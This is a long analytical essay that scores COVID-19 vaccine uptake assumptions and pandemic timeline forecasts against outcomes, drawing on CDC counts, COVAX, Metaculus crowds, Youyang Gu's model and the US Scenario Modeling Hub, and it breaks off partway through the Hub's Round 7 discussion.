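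English planners underestimated uptake and overestimated waste. They assumed that 75% of adults would take two doses, but 85% had done so by the end of October. Uptake of the influenza vaccine would have been a misleading guide, since only 72% of over-65s and 45% of younger people at clinical risk had taken it in the winter of 2019–20. Planners also expected to waste 15 to 20% of doses, but wasted about 4%.

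The errors in assumed uptake and waste largely cancelled out, so planners could get the total order about right even though their uptake assumption was off by ten points. Under the planning assumptions, England needed between 88 and 94 two-dose courses for every 100 adults. With the actual uptake and waste, it needed about 89.

They also underestimated how many people would go to general practitioners (GPs) and pharmacies, which gave 71% of doses instead of the expected 56%, at £24 a dose compared with £34 at the dedicated vaccination centres. The programme did worse with children. It aimed to vaccinate most 12- to 15-year-olds by late October 2021 but reached only 25%, partly because delivery through schools was difficult. By the end of January 2022, after the health service had opened other sites to them, 58% had received a dose.

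In April 2026 Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, likewise described the delivery programmes as largely successful. She said delivery had exceeded its coverage targets, as reported by Boad (2026) in *Covid-19 vaccine rollout a “success story”*. According to her *Module 4 Chair’s Statement*, almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose in July 2021, compared with about 90% in Scotland and Wales and nearly 82% in Northern Ireland.

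The inquiry also found lower uptake in deprived areas and some ethnic minority communities. *Praise for Covid vaccine roll-out* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that by 27 June 2021, 96% of White British people aged 50 and over had received a dose, but the figure was 29% lower among Black Caribbean people. National uptake could therefore exceed the planning assumption while uptake in some communities remained well below it. Hallett attributed part of the gap to a lack of trust in authority, and recommended local campaigns and better evaluation of what raises uptake.

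### COVAX and the global goals

The global programme, COVAX, missed its targets by far more. WHO, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the research funder CEPI ran it to buy and share out vaccines, mainly for poorer countries. It aimed to deliver two billion doses in 2021, but in September it lowered its forecast for the year to about 1.4 billion. It shipped its billionth dose in mid-January 2022, so it had delivered less than half of its original goal by the end of 2021.

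WHO wanted every country to vaccinate 40% of its population by the end of 2021 and 70% by the middle of 2022. Of its 194 member states, 92 missed the first goal, and only 58 met the second on time.

Rich countries had bought much of the early supply. By April 2021 the United States had ordered 1.2 billion doses, or about 3.6 for each resident. By October the United Kingdom had contracts or agreements for more than 340 million, about five for each resident. Both governments ordered more than they expected to use, in case some vaccines failed. Of the doses the United States had ordered by April, 500 million were for vaccines that US regulators had not authorised. Even so, the orders put both countries ahead of most others for deliveries.

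India restricted vaccine exports in the spring of 2021, during its Delta wave. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which did not resume shipments to the scheme until late November. Donations from rich countries made up part of the loss, but they often arrived close to their expiry date. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million donated doses, mostly because too little shelf life remained. Many health ministries also lacked money for refrigerators, transport and vaccinators, a problem American states had faced a year earlier.

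Vaccine refusal could not have been the main constraint in August 2021, when only 1.3% of people in low-income countries had received a dose. Vaccine was much more plentiful by mid-2022, so weak delivery and low demand, as well as the late start, contributed to missing the 70% goal.

### When more people were vaccinated than existed

Anyone scoring these forecasts relies on the official count, which recorded some second doses and boosters as first doses and so understated coverage with later doses. These errors occurred because CDC received the records without names and could not always link one person's doses from different states or providers.

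By 5 December 2021, CDC had counted 55.4 million people aged 65 and over with at least one dose, more than the 2019 census estimate of 54.1 million for the whole age group, according to KFF Health News' *Health Experts Worry CDC’s Covid Vaccination Rates Appear Inflated*. The older population had grown since 2019, but not enough to make near-universal coverage believable. CDC's public tracker showed 99.9% coverage, the highest figure it would display, whereas a KFF poll in November had found 89% and a YouGov poll 83%. In Pennsylvania, CDC counted 3.1 million vaccinated people over 65, although the state had only 2.4 million people in that age group.

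On 9 December CDC lowered the cap to 95%. This hid the least plausible percentages but did not correct the underlying records or change inflated figures below 95%. Removing duplicate records did more to correct the figures. When CDC and Pennsylvania reviewed the state's records in late November, the share of older people recorded as fully vaccinated fell from 92.5% to 84%. Other errors made coverage look too low, because some states' own systems missed doses given in pharmacies, in federal facilities or across a state border.

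The errors hardly affect the verdict on the July 2021 goal, because KFF's polls and CDC's count agreed closely that spring and summer. They began to diverge in the autumn, when boosters arrived. Between September and November, one-dose coverage of adults rose from 72% to 73% in KFF's polls and from 75% to 81% in CDC's count.

The accuracy of the 2020 opinion polls is harder to judge. Polls late that year found 71 to 73% of adults willing to be vaccinated. That looks far too pessimistic compared with CDC's figure of about 85% of adults with a first dose by mid-December 2021, but almost exactly right compared with KFF's survey figure of 73%. Liz Hamel, who directs KFF's survey research, thought the truth might lie between the two. Vaccinated people were more likely to answer some surveys, but that bias would raise a survey's estimate, so it cannot explain why KFF's figure was lower than CDC's.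 A true figure in the high seventies seems reasonable, in which case the polls underestimated first-dose uptake by about five points instead of twelve or more.

Booster coverage was probably higher than CDC's records showed. By 5 December 2021, CDC had recorded boosters for about 47% of people aged 65 and over. If 89% of the age group had actually received a first dose, the first-dose count was about 7.3 million too high. If all of those extra entries were misfiled boosters, true booster coverage was about 60%. That figure is an upper limit, because some of the entries must have been second doses.

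### From two doses to a yearly vaccine

Even with that correction, far fewer people took each later dose. By May 2023, about a quarter as many Americans had taken the updated booster as had completed the primary series. A vaccine shortage did not cause the drop. CDC surveys found that a little under a quarter of adults took each season's vaccine in 2023–24 and 2024–25.

In August 2025 the FDA limited its COVID-19 vaccine approvals to people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk, so a fall in coverage among all adults in 2025–26 would not necessarily mean that more people were refusing vaccination.

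CDC now has a measure for older people that avoids the earlier problem of linking doses to individuals. CDC's *COVID-19 Vaccination Coverage, Adults 65 Years and Older, United States* (2026) describes estimates for the three seasons from 2023–24 to 2025–26, based on insurance claims from traditional Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. Because each claim belongs to an identified patient, a repeat dose is much less likely to be counted as a new person's first. The method also allows for people who die or leave the programme during the season. However, it excludes older people in private Medicare plans and misses any dose for which nobody filed a claim. The estimates are therefore better for comparing these three seasons with one another than with the counts of 2021 to 2023.

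## Published timelines and forecasting crowds, scored against events

Predicting when the pandemic would end required predicting how many people would get vaccinated and how the virus would behave afterward. Forecasters predicted vaccine uptake well. In the American timeline that is easiest to check, the forecast for first-dose coverage at the end of 2021 was 60 to 70% of the population, and the CDC's count in mid-December was 72.5%. The timeline's upper estimate for deaths by the end of the year was 700,000, but more than 800,000 people had died by then.

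### Vaccines arrived sooner than forecasters expected

In 2020 most forecasters were too pessimistic. In May, Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported a 9% chance of a widely available vaccine before April 2021, an estimate from Good Judgment, a company that runs a network of forecasters for paying clients. Whether this happened depends on what "widely available" means, since tens of millions of Americans had received a dose by the end of March but many adults were not yet eligible.

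Forecasts with clearer definitions were too pessimistic. McAndrew, Cambeiro and Besiroglu, in *Aggregating probabilistic predictions of the safety, efficacy, and timing of a COVID-19 vaccine*, surveyed 10 subject experts and 11 trained forecasters between June and September 2020. The trained forecasters ranked in the top 1% on Metaculus, a website that scores people's probability forecasts for accuracy. In June the combined group gave a 12% chance that a vaccine would show at least 70% efficacy by 10 December, and its median date for that result was 13 August 2021. It gave a 10% chance that an approved vaccine would reach 100,000 people in the United States or the European Union by the end of 2020, and about a one-in-three chance that this would not happen by the end of 2021. The CDC had counted 2.8 million vaccinated Americans by 30 December 2020. In August the group expected a vaccine with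 emergency authorisation to be 50% effective.

The group predicted the approval date more accurately as it approached. In September its median forecast for emergency authorisation in the United States was January 2021, one month too late. But McAndrew and colleagues could score only six of their 26 questions, partly because many depended on full regulatory approval, which no COVID-19 vaccine yet had. Trained forecasters scored somewhat better than experts on those six, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

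Vaccine specialists had similar doubts. *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 28 of them, mostly Canadian. Their median forecast was a 40% chance that the first field study would fail to show efficacy, and a 30% chance that a widely used vaccine would carry the most serious type of safety warning, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). By December, their caution about efficacy, which had looked like the hardest step, had proved wrong. That may have made later warnings easier to discount, even though these were about transmission and variants, which the trials had not tested.

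### Fauci's forecast and its unmet condition

In December 2020, Fauci forecast that life would be near normal by the end of 2021 if 75 to 80% of the population took a vaccine over the second quarter of that year. Life was not near normal by then, but this cannot refute the forecast because the country did not meet its condition.

Fauci's audience had a good reason to doubt that the country would meet his condition. When Michelle Williams, dean of Harvard's school of public health, introduced him that day, she pointed out that only 60% of Americans in Pew's latest survey would take a vaccine, which she considered dangerously low if the goal was to end the pandemic, the Harvard Gazette reported.

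The forecast would probably have failed even if Americans had done everything Fauci hoped. By the threshold arithmetic, a variant like Delta keeps spreading at 80% coverage unless most people are also immune from past infection.

Most people want a forecast to tell them the overall chance of an outcome, which a conditional forecast does not give. A forecaster might think normality is 80% likely if the country meets the condition and 20% likely if it does not, and give the country a 30% chance of meeting it. The overall chance of normality is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38%, so the forecaster can be confident in the conditional forecast and still think normality will probably not happen. Fauci gave no probability for his condition, so nobody can work out how likely he thought a normal end to 2021 was. It is fairer to criticize him for that omission than to mark his forecast wrong.

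In September 2020, Metaculus asked its users how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2021 if the country did or did not allow trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The crowd forecast 295,000 deaths with such trials and 343,000 without, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday*, a blog post from February 2021. The United States held no such trials, so there is no way to score the first forecast or the difference between the two, which was what mattered for policy. The second forecast was too low, since about 460,000 people had died in 2021 by mid-December.

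### McKinsey's moving date

The consultancy McKinsey revised its timeline every few months, which shows how it responded to news. In September, its *US most likely to reach COVID-19 herd immunity in second half of 2021* (2020) gave the third or fourth quarter of 2021 as the most likely time. The second quarter was possible if vaccines were highly effective and the launch went smoothly, but problems with efficacy or safety could extend the pandemic until 2022 or later. McKinsey based its reasoning on vaccine makers' public statements and consumer surveys, according to a copy of the article in Communications Today.

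By January 2021 more contagious variants had appeared and the vaccine rollout had started slowly. McKinsey's *US herd immunity* (2021) therefore moved the expected date back by about one month. It drew the forecast as a curve, labelled "illustrative", that peaked between the third and fourth quarters of 2021 and had a tail running past the third quarter of 2023. It also listed six things that could cause delay. At least three of them happened: more infectious variants raised the threshold, vaccination slowed earlier than hoped, and immunity to infection did not last. McKinsey gave no probability for any of the six, so a reader could not tell whether a delay of one month was enough.

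McKinsey revised its forecast in the wrong direction in March. According to Complexity Digest's *When will the COVID-19 pandemic end?* (2021), it thought better vaccine supply made herd immunity most likely in the third quarter for the United States and Britain and in the fourth for the European Union. Some officials had become more cautious by then. Biden had said in February that herd immunity before the end of summer would be "very difficult", and members of his team were warning privately that it might not come until Thanksgiving or the start of winter, according to a Daily Beast report quoted by TheBlaze.

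The Delta variant then made the forecast out of date. In early August, Court (2021) reported a herd immunity threshold of well over 80% in *Thanks to the Delta variant, the threshold for herd immunity is now even higher*. Later that month, McKinsey concluded in an article republished by the World Economic Forum (2021) that Delta had put herd immunity out of reach in most countries for the time being.

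McKinsey also defended its original forecast as reasonable. *A transition toward normalcy is possible* (2021) argued that the United States, Canada and many European countries would probably have reached herd immunity by then if they had faced only the original virus and a high share of eligible people had taken the vaccine. The threshold arithmetic makes this plausible, but the argument excludes new variants and low vaccine uptake after both had occurred. Both dangers were on the January list, and a forecast of the date had to allow for them. A year later, McKinsey's *When will the COVID-19 pandemic end?* (2022) noted that average daily deaths in the United States were still two to four times the long-term average for influenza.

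### Youyang Gu's forecast, item by item

Youyang Gu, a data scientist who had already built a popular model of the epidemic, published a forecast that is much easier to score. He first posted *Path to Normality* (Gu, 2020) on 9 December 2020, the day of Fauci's Harvard talk, and last updated the model on 5 March 2021. He stated his assumptions and dated most of his revisions. He defined normality as the removal of all COVID-19 restrictions in most states, and warned that the results could be "drastically different" if any assumption failed.

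The table compares his main expectations from early 2021 with what happened. The outcomes are mostly CDC counts. The share of adults who were fully vaccinated on 28 July comes from Moghadas, Sah and colleagues (2021).

| What Gu expected | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than Operation Warp Speed's 20 million doses by the end of 2020 | 2.8 million | Right |
| A peak of about 3 million doses a day | More than 3 million in mid-April | Right |
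| A vaccine for every willing adult by May or June 2021 | All states opened to adults in April | Right, a little late |
| More than 60% of adults fully vaccinated by June | 60% on 28 July | Too early |
| 60–70% of the population (about 220 million) with a first dose by the end of 2021 | 72.5% (240.8 million) on 18 December | Slightly too low |
| Low deaths at some point between May and July | About 206 a day at the end of June | Right, but temporary |
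| 600,000 deaths by the end of 2021, give or take 100,000 | 800,939 by 15 December | Much too low |
| 100–120 million people infected by the end of 2021 | No direct count | Probably too low |
| Restrictions lifted in most states between June and August | Many lifted, but some cities urged masks again in July | Arguable |
| The country near herd immunity between June and August | A large Delta wave | Wrong |

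The forecasts of supply and vaccination did well. The first-dose forecast may have been more accurate than it looks, because CDC recorded some boosters as first doses. If true adult coverage in December was about 78%, the middle of the range that the polls and the CDC count suggest, then about 223 million people of all ages had taken a first dose, compared with the figure of about 220 million that Gu had expected.

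Gu forecast about 300,000 more deaths between mid-December 2020 and the end of 2021, far fewer than the roughly 500,000 that occurred. The country had passed his best estimate for the whole year by 30 June, so almost all the deaths from Delta came on top of it. His range was too narrow, a common fault in pandemic forecasts. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that asked 140 British experts for ranges they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth. The experts did better than the public but still substantially underestimated how large the pandemic would be by the end of that year.

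Gu's own assumptions show that even an accurate forecast of vaccination could be wrong about its effect on the epidemic. He assumed that 85% of people who took a vaccine would become immune and stay immune through 2021, so vaccinating 66% of the population would make 56% immune. He also expected about a third of Americans to have caught the virus by the end of the year, and about 30% of those to have lost their immunity. If vaccination and infection are independent, as he assumed, about 66% of the population would be immune from one or both. With an R0 of 3, each case would then infect 1.02 others, leaving the epidemic almost exactly at the threshold between growth and decline. With an R0 of 6, closer to Delta's, each case would infect 2.0 others, so cases would double with each round of infection even before any vaccine protection faded.

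Gu modelled only one variant, Alpha, first identified in Britain, and warned that his estimates might not hold if other variants spread. His forecast was therefore conditional, like Fauci's. But he offered his projected number of deaths as a best estimate of what would happen, so it is fair to score it.

He also gave up on herd immunity early. On 11 February 2021 he renamed the page from "Path to Herd Immunity" to "Path to Normality", because theoretical herd immunity in 2021 looked increasingly unlikely, mainly due to hesitancy and the late arrival of a children's vaccine. He thought that getting close to the threshold might prevent large outbreaks, and that 50 to 70% immunity could be enough in most scenarios. This belief was the more serious mistake, because it let him keep the same date for normal life after giving up on herd immunity. In August, after Delta had spread, the Harvard epidemiologist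 William Hanage said that the focus on herd immunity had given people "an unrealistic vision of how the pandemic comes to a close", TribLive reported.

Others used Gu's infection estimates less carefully. In March 2021, Reason's *How Far Are We From COVID-19 Herd Immunity?* added together 74 million people with at least one dose, 90 million who had probably had the virus, and 75 million vaccinations expected over the next month. The total of about 240 million would pass 70% of the population by mid-April. The article noted that some people were in both groups but did not subtract them. If vaccination and infection were independent, the total would have been about 199 million, or 60%. The article also counted every future dose as a newly vaccinated person, although many were second doses.

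Gu had estimated 98 million infections by March, according to the same article, so his forecast for the whole year allowed for at most 22 million more. Reported cases passed 100,000 a day again by the end of July, according to a Metaculus question on daily cases (2021). If true infections were two to four times the reported number, as Gu estimated in January, sixty days at 100,000 reported cases a day would add 12 to 24 million infections.

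### Crowds looking a few weeks ahead

For *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*, Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) ran six monthly surveys of users of Metaculus and of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, between January and June 2021. The surveys collected 2,021 forecasts from 404 people, which the researchers averaged with equal weight. The questions covered cases, hospital admissions, deaths, doses and variants one to three weeks ahead. Only the Metaculus users answered the questions about doses, as McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Chimeric forecasting*.

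The error in forecasting how many people would have a first dose fell from 18% in the first forecast to 2% in the last. Part of that improvement comes from how the researchers measured the error. They divided it by the total number of people vaccinated so far, which grew every week, while the number who might still be added in the next few weeks shrank. Measured in people, the error still fell, but by a smaller proportion, from 9.6 million to 3.8 million.

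The error in forecasts of full vaccination fell slightly as a percentage, from 6.1% at first to 5.8% at the end, but rose from 3.7 million people to 9.2 million. By mid-July only about 2 million people a week were completing the primary series, so an error of 9.2 million equaled more than four weeks of progress, in a forecast that looked no more than three weeks ahead.

The crowd's forecasts of deaths were off by 7% on average, compared with 10% for an ensemble of up to 48 computer models. For cases, both were off by about 33% on average. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so people forecasting deaths two weeks ahead can already see most of the cases that will cause them, but they have no comparable early sign of next month's cases.

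Forecasts of variants were the least accurate, with an average error of 57%. In June, Metaculus (2021) asked what share of cases in the two weeks to 3 July would come from the variants that partly escape immunity. The crowd expected about 21%, and the actual figure was 9%. That figure cannot have included Delta, which would cause the summer wave, because Delta alone accounted for about a quarter of American cases in the previous two weeks.

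Good Judgment Open's own questions also show that vaccination slowed sooner than the people who set them had allowed for. In May, Good Judgment Open (2021) asked how many Americans would have had a first dose by the end of the month, with seven possible ranges from fewer than 170 million to more than 220 million. The answer was in the second lowest range, and on the last day the crowd split evenly between the lowest two. For the end of June, the ranges went up to 235 million or more, and the answer was again in the second lowest, 175 to 185 million. The crowd was certain of the right answer when that question closed. Forecasts made on the final day are weak evidence of whether people had foreseen the slowdown.

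### Crowds looking several months ahead

Longer-range questions are a better test of whether forecasters anticipated what happened that summer. At first, Metaculus users were too cautious. Astral Codex Ten reported that in early February 2021 they expected an announcement on about 19 May that any adult could get a vaccine, but Biden's deadline for states to open vaccination to all adults was 19 April. They also expected the weekly average of cases to fall below a tenth of its peak on 12 June, but it did so on 23 May, according to Metaculus' record of the question.

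Forecasting crowds were too optimistic about vaccination later in the campaign. The crowd's median for michaelchen's (2021) question, *When will 150 million Americans be vaccinated against COVID-19?*, was 11 June, and the country reached that number on 18 June. The median for Metaculus' *When will 50% of the US population be vaccinated against Covid-19?* (2021) was 19 June, with half the probability between 4 June and 7 July. The country did not reach 50% until 31 July.

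These two results are consistent because, when vaccination slows, a small error in forecast coverage can mean a large error in the forecast date. On about 19 June, some 45% of the population had completed the primary series, so the crowd had overestimated coverage by only five percentage points. The country took six more weeks to add those five points because so few people were still coming forward.

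The crowd made a larger error about deaths. In early February it expected almost 690,000 Americans to have died of COVID by the end of 2021, closer than Gu's 600,000 but still at least 110,000 too few. The Astral Codex Ten post guessed 750,000 because variants might reinfect people, or vaccine refusal might leave the country without herd immunity the following winter. On Metaculus' *When will the US pass 1 million cumulative COVID deaths?* (2021), which closed to forecasts in May 2021, the crowd gave a 68.5% chance that the total would not pass a million by 29 November 2022. The total had passed a million by 25 May 2022.

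Direct forecasts of herd immunity ran into a problem with definitions. *When will the United States reach herd immunity (>230M) for COVID-19?* (ethulin, 2020), from November 2020, used a fixed number, about 70% of the population, as the test. The crowd's last median date was 10 January 2022, and Metaculus recorded the threshold as reached on 22 November 2021. Two days later scientists reported Omicron to WHO, and the country soon had a wave that herd immunity should have prevented. The equivalent British question, *When will the UK reach herd immunity (>53.3m) for Covid-19?* (jewelsnbinoculars, 2021), had a median of 13 May 2022, and Metaculus eventually resolved it as "ambiguous".

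In early 2021, Good Judgment's forecasters estimated when airport checkpoints would next screen at least 1.4 million travellers a day for a full week, a rough guide to when they expected ordinary life to resume. They gave about a one-in-three chance that travel would not reach that level until after August. They were much more confident about vaccine supply, giving a 94% chance that there would be enough doses for 200 million people by the end of June.

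The Metaculus crowd's most useful forecasts covered events that the two-dose plan left out. In early February 2021 it gave a 60% chance that the CDC would recommend before 2023 that vaccinated people take another vaccine because of a mutation. The CDC recommended a booster adapted to Omicron in September 2022. The crowd also gave a 37% chance that a variant able to infect people with earlier immunity would cause more than 10 million infections worldwide by the end of 2021. Astral Codex Ten objected that the question did not specify how easily the variant had to infect immune people. Even so, a 37% chance was too high for herd immunity by the autumn to be treated as close to certain.

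### Forecasters who expected the virus to stay

Some scientists rejected the timetable while most Americans were still waiting for a first dose. In early 2021 a researcher at the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) argued in Think Global Health that herd immunity by the next winter was possible but increasingly unlikely. IHME forecast that no more than 40% of Americans would be immune by July. The reasoning began with a survey of Facebook users, in which about a quarter of adults said they would refuse a vaccine and another quarter were unsure. If half of the unsure agreed, 62.5% of adults, or less than half of the population, would take one. IHME also assumed that vaccines were only half as good at blocking infection as at preventing severe disease. About a quarter of the population would then be immune through vaccination, and past infections would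 raise the total to 40 to 50% by the autumn.

The article concluded that this might be enough in summer, when the virus spreads less easily, but probably not enough to prevent another wave in winter. The winter wave came, but IHME got some of the details wrong. Uptake was much higher than it assumed, with 67% of adults having had a first dose by 4 July on CDC's count and more by December. Summer didn't bring seasonal herd immunity either, since almost 200,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between the end of June and mid-December. IHME's assumption about protection against infection was too pessimistic for the first months after vaccination, but it was a fair guess at how well two doses would work against Delta half a year later.

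IHME also expected far fewer deaths in the second winter because vaccination would prevent severe disease. Deaths fell, but by less than this forecast suggested. About 199,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between mid-December 2021 and late May 2022, compared with 243,000 in just the three months from December 2020 to February 2021.

The forecast of 40% immunity by July is harder to score, because nobody could measure the immune share directly. Moghadas and colleagues noted that the number of unreported infections was uncertain. Later in 2021, when Delta was dominant, IHME estimated that 56% of Americans were immune to it. In the same briefing, IHME forecast that 60% of the population would be fully vaccinated by 1 January, which was almost exact: CDC's December count was 61%. Its forecast that 206 million people would have a first dose by then was much too low. CDC counted 240.8 million, though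 misrecorded boosters account for some of the gap.

European scientists gave a similar warning, based on what they knew in April 2021. In *A look into the future of the COVID-19 pandemic in Europe*, Iftekhar, Priesemann and colleagues (2021) thought that countries could probably not lift every restriction that summer without risking more outbreaks. They expected indoor contact to speed up transmission in the autumn and feared that governments would bring measures back too late. But they also thought that countries with high uptake would have only modest winter waves at worst if they kept moderate precautions such as masks and limits on large indoor gatherings, though new variants might change this. Their forecast depended on government policy as well as vaccination, which makes it nearly as hard to score as Fauci's.

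The best-known sceptical result is a January 2021 survey in which the journal *Nature* asked more than 100 immunologists, virologists and infectious-disease researchers whether the virus could be eradicated. *Herd immunity: challenges and the way forward in Korea* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that 89% thought it likely or very likely that the virus would become endemic, meaning that it would keep circulating in parts of the world for years. They were right, but *Nature* had not asked them when the emergency would end. Respondents could expect the virus to become endemic and still expect a normal autumn, and more than a third thought that some regions could eliminate it. Oh and colleagues, who worked at South Korea's disease control agency, described a government plan to reach herd immunity by November 2021 and also expected the virus to persist, much as influenza does.

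The respondents' reasons conflicted more directly with the two-dose timetable. *The Coronavirus Is Here to Stay*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's article, reported that more than 70% expected the virus to keep circulating partly because it would evolve to escape immunity, and that more than half named waning immunity as a main cause. Gu was still updating his model when the article appeared in February. He assumed in it that the vaccines would work against Alpha and protect people at least until the end of the year.

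## Scenario models and their assumptions about uptake

The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, the largest American effort to produce scenario projections, assumed vaccination levels that were wrong nearly half the time. Those mistakes caused much less error in its projections than new variants and waning immunity did. In July 2021 the Hub projected that raising coverage from 70% to 80% of eligible people would prevent 21,000 deaths by the new year. The Delta wave killed at least 100,000 more people than the Hub had projected at either level of coverage.

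### How the Hub worked

Modellers working with federal and state health officials set up the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 to project the epidemic months ahead. In most rounds the organisers chose two uncertainties and set two levels for each, which gave four scenarios. One round combined high or low vaccination with a moderate or steep decline in precautions. Four to nine teams then ran the same scenarios through their own models and projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next three to twelve months. Each team set its own assumptions for whatever the scenarios left open, which often included how well the vaccines blocked infection and how quickly protection faded.

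The Hub then pooled the teams' projections. Each projection implied a probability that deaths in a given week would be no higher than a certain number, such as 5,000. For each number, the Hub usually dropped the highest and lowest probabilities and averaged the rest. The pooled range was therefore wider when teams disagreed. Lessler (2023) reported that the Hub had completed 18 rounds by July 2023.

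A scenario projection can go wrong because the organisers assumed the wrong level of vaccination, or because the models miscalculated the effects of the right level. The two errors can also cancel out, so a projection that matches events may still be unsound. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, tried to separate these errors for the 14 rounds published between February 2021 and November 2022. They first compared the assumptions with what happened. They then excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant became dominant, and for the remaining weeks kept only the scenarios closest to reality. They judged the models mainly on what was left, which was 31% of the projected weeks.

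### How often the assumptions about uptake held

The organisers usually tried to choose two assumptions that the real outcome would fall between. The table shows how often they succeeded for vaccine coverage. In some rounds they specified coverage over time, and in others only the level at which it would stop rising.

| Round | Vaccination assumed | Was actual coverage within the assumed range? |
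|---|---|---|
| 1 | Primary series, over time | 8 of 26 weeks (31%) |
| 2 | Primary series, over time | 26 of 26 weeks (100%) |
| 3 | Primary series, over time | 14 of 26 weeks (54%) |
| 4 | Primary series, over time | 3 of 26 weeks (12%) |
| 5 and 6 | Primary series, final level | Yes |
| 7 | Primary series, final level | No, both assumptions were too low |
| 9 | Children aged 5 to 11, over time | 19 of 19 weeks (100%) |
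| 14 | Updated booster, over time | 23 of 23 weeks (100%) |
| 15 | Updated booster, over time | 9 of 24 weeks (38%) |
| 16 | Updated booster, final level | No, both assumptions were too high |

Howerton and colleagues give an overall success rate of 55% of weeks for the rounds that specified coverage over time. That matches the table if Round 9 is left out; with Round 9, the rate is 60%. Leaving it out makes sense because one of its two assumptions was that no young children would get vaccinated, so its perfect score shows only that uptake never rose above the other assumption.

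The 14 rounds contained 19 pairs of assumptions that could be checked against data, and in 14 of the pairs the real value fell between the two assumptions. All five failures were about vaccine coverage. The eight pairs about variants and waning all succeeded, although one study puts Delta's transmissibility above the assumed range. This is weak evidence that the virus was easier to predict than people were, because the organisers set the ranges for variants that scientists had already begun to measure. When an unforeseen variant arrived, the evaluation treated the rest of the round as invalid rather than counting a failed assumption. The evaluation also could not check the assumptions about precautions, for lack of suitable data.

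The first rounds misjudged the pace of the campaign. Coverage was within the range in eight of Round 1's first 13 weeks and outside it every week after that. Records of doses given show that even Round 4's lower assumption was too optimistic about how long the spring pace would last. That assumption was 45 million first doses of the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines a month from April to September 2021, until 75% of each group had one. At that pace, adults would have reached the 75% ceiling by the end of June. But by early June clinics were giving only about a million doses a day of all kinds, or 30 million a month, and 67% of adults had a first dose by 4 July.

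In Round 2, the organisers had instead assumed too little uptake in their pessimistic scenarios, which capped coverage at 50% in every priority group. Actual coverage passed that cap.

Round 7's assumptions about uptake may have been reasonable. Based on surveys of vaccine hesitancy, it assumed that coverage would level off at 70% or 80% of people aged 12 and over. The evaluation judged both figures too low because CDC's count put first-dose coverage of adults at about 85% in mid-December. But misrecorded boosters inflated that count, and the true figure was probably in the high 70s, within the assumed range.

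### How long the scenarios lasted, and how well the models did

Unforeseen variants overtook seven of the Hub's 14 rounds of projections, on average 22 weeks into the projection period (median 16). The Hub took an average of five weeks to publish results after fixing the scenarios, so some of that time had already passed by publication. Omicron spread so quickly that the Hub abandoned Round 10 before releasing it. A plan to reach and maintain herd immunity through vaccination needed its assumptions to hold for much longer than five months.

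The pooled projections understated the uncertainty, though much less than the individual models did. Their 95% intervals contained the real figure about 79% of the time, compared with about 40% for a typical single model. The pooled projections scored 39 to 58% better than assuming that current levels would continue, but worse than forecasts made four weeks ahead, which could use more recent data.

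The Hub was weakest at anticipating when things would get worse. Howerton and colleagues classified each week in each state as rising, flat or falling, and the median projection caught only 24% of the rises. Choosing among the three at random would have caught 33%. The projection was flat in about half of the rising weeks and falling in 23%. Pooling the models explains part of this. If some models put a peak in September and others in November, the middle of the combined range may show no clear peak. The upper end of the range caught 46% of the rises but gave more false alarms.

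The Hub did best during the first Omicron wave, when it had early data from South Africa. On 22 December 2021 it warned that cases would probably exceed the Delta peak by the first week of January (Scenario Modeling Hub, 2022). Round 12 then projected that hospital admissions would peak at 146,000 to 193,000 a week, depending on the scenario, and the actual peak was about 150,000. The Hub published that round in late January, when the wave was near its peak, so this was a short-range success. Howerton and colleagues thought Omicron was easier to project because it escaped so much existing immunity and people's behaviour was fairly stable. Differences in vaccination between places therefore mattered less than usual.

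### The May 2021 report

The Hub's fourth round illustrates both kinds of error. Borchering, Viboud and colleagues (2021) presented it on 14 May in a CDC report, *Modeling of Future COVID-19 Cases, Hospitalizations, and Deaths*. Six teams used data up to 27 March to project the epidemic to late September. In the high-vaccination scenarios, Americans would receive 50 million first doses of the two mRNA vaccines a month, coverage could reach 90% in each group, and two doses would be 95% effective against symptoms. In the low-vaccination scenarios, the figures were 45 million, 75% and 85%. Precautions would decline by either 50% or 80% between April and September. The only new variant included was Alpha, assumed to be 50% more transmissible than earlier strains.

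In all four scenarios, cases rose through May and fell sharply by July, and weekly deaths peaked in May at 7,000 to 11,100. The actual rise did not last, and by 23 May the weekly average of cases was below a tenth of its January peak. Since no unforeseen variant had yet become dominant and vaccination had only just begun to slow, most of this error probably came from the models and their assumptions about precautions. The evaluation found that Round 4 had projected an Alpha wave that was too long and too large.

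The projection of low case numbers by July held only briefly. Delta became dominant in the last week of June, halfway through the projection period, and cases were above 100,000 a day by the end of July. This time the main error was in the assumptions, because no scenario included a variant more transmissible than Alpha. Two of the six models did project a late-summer resurgence if vaccination was low. Borchering and colleagues said that their treatment of Alpha could stand in for more transmissible variants in general, but that other variants might have different effects. They also warned that their projections were not forecasts of the most likely outcome, though a reader who saw only the main finding of a sharp decline by July could easily have mistaken it for a forecast.

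### Round 7 and the Delta wave

By early July the Hub had added Delta to its scenarios. *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the United States in July—December 2021* (Truelove, Smith and colleagues, 2022) describes how nine teams projected the second half of the year. The teams combined the two coverage levels, 70% and 80%, with a Delta variant either 40% or 60% more transmissible than Alpha. The 60% figure was closer to later estimates, and the table uses it to compare the projections at both coverage levels with what happened. The reported peaks come from the same paper, and the reported death total is CDC's count from 30 June to 15 December, before Omicron took over.

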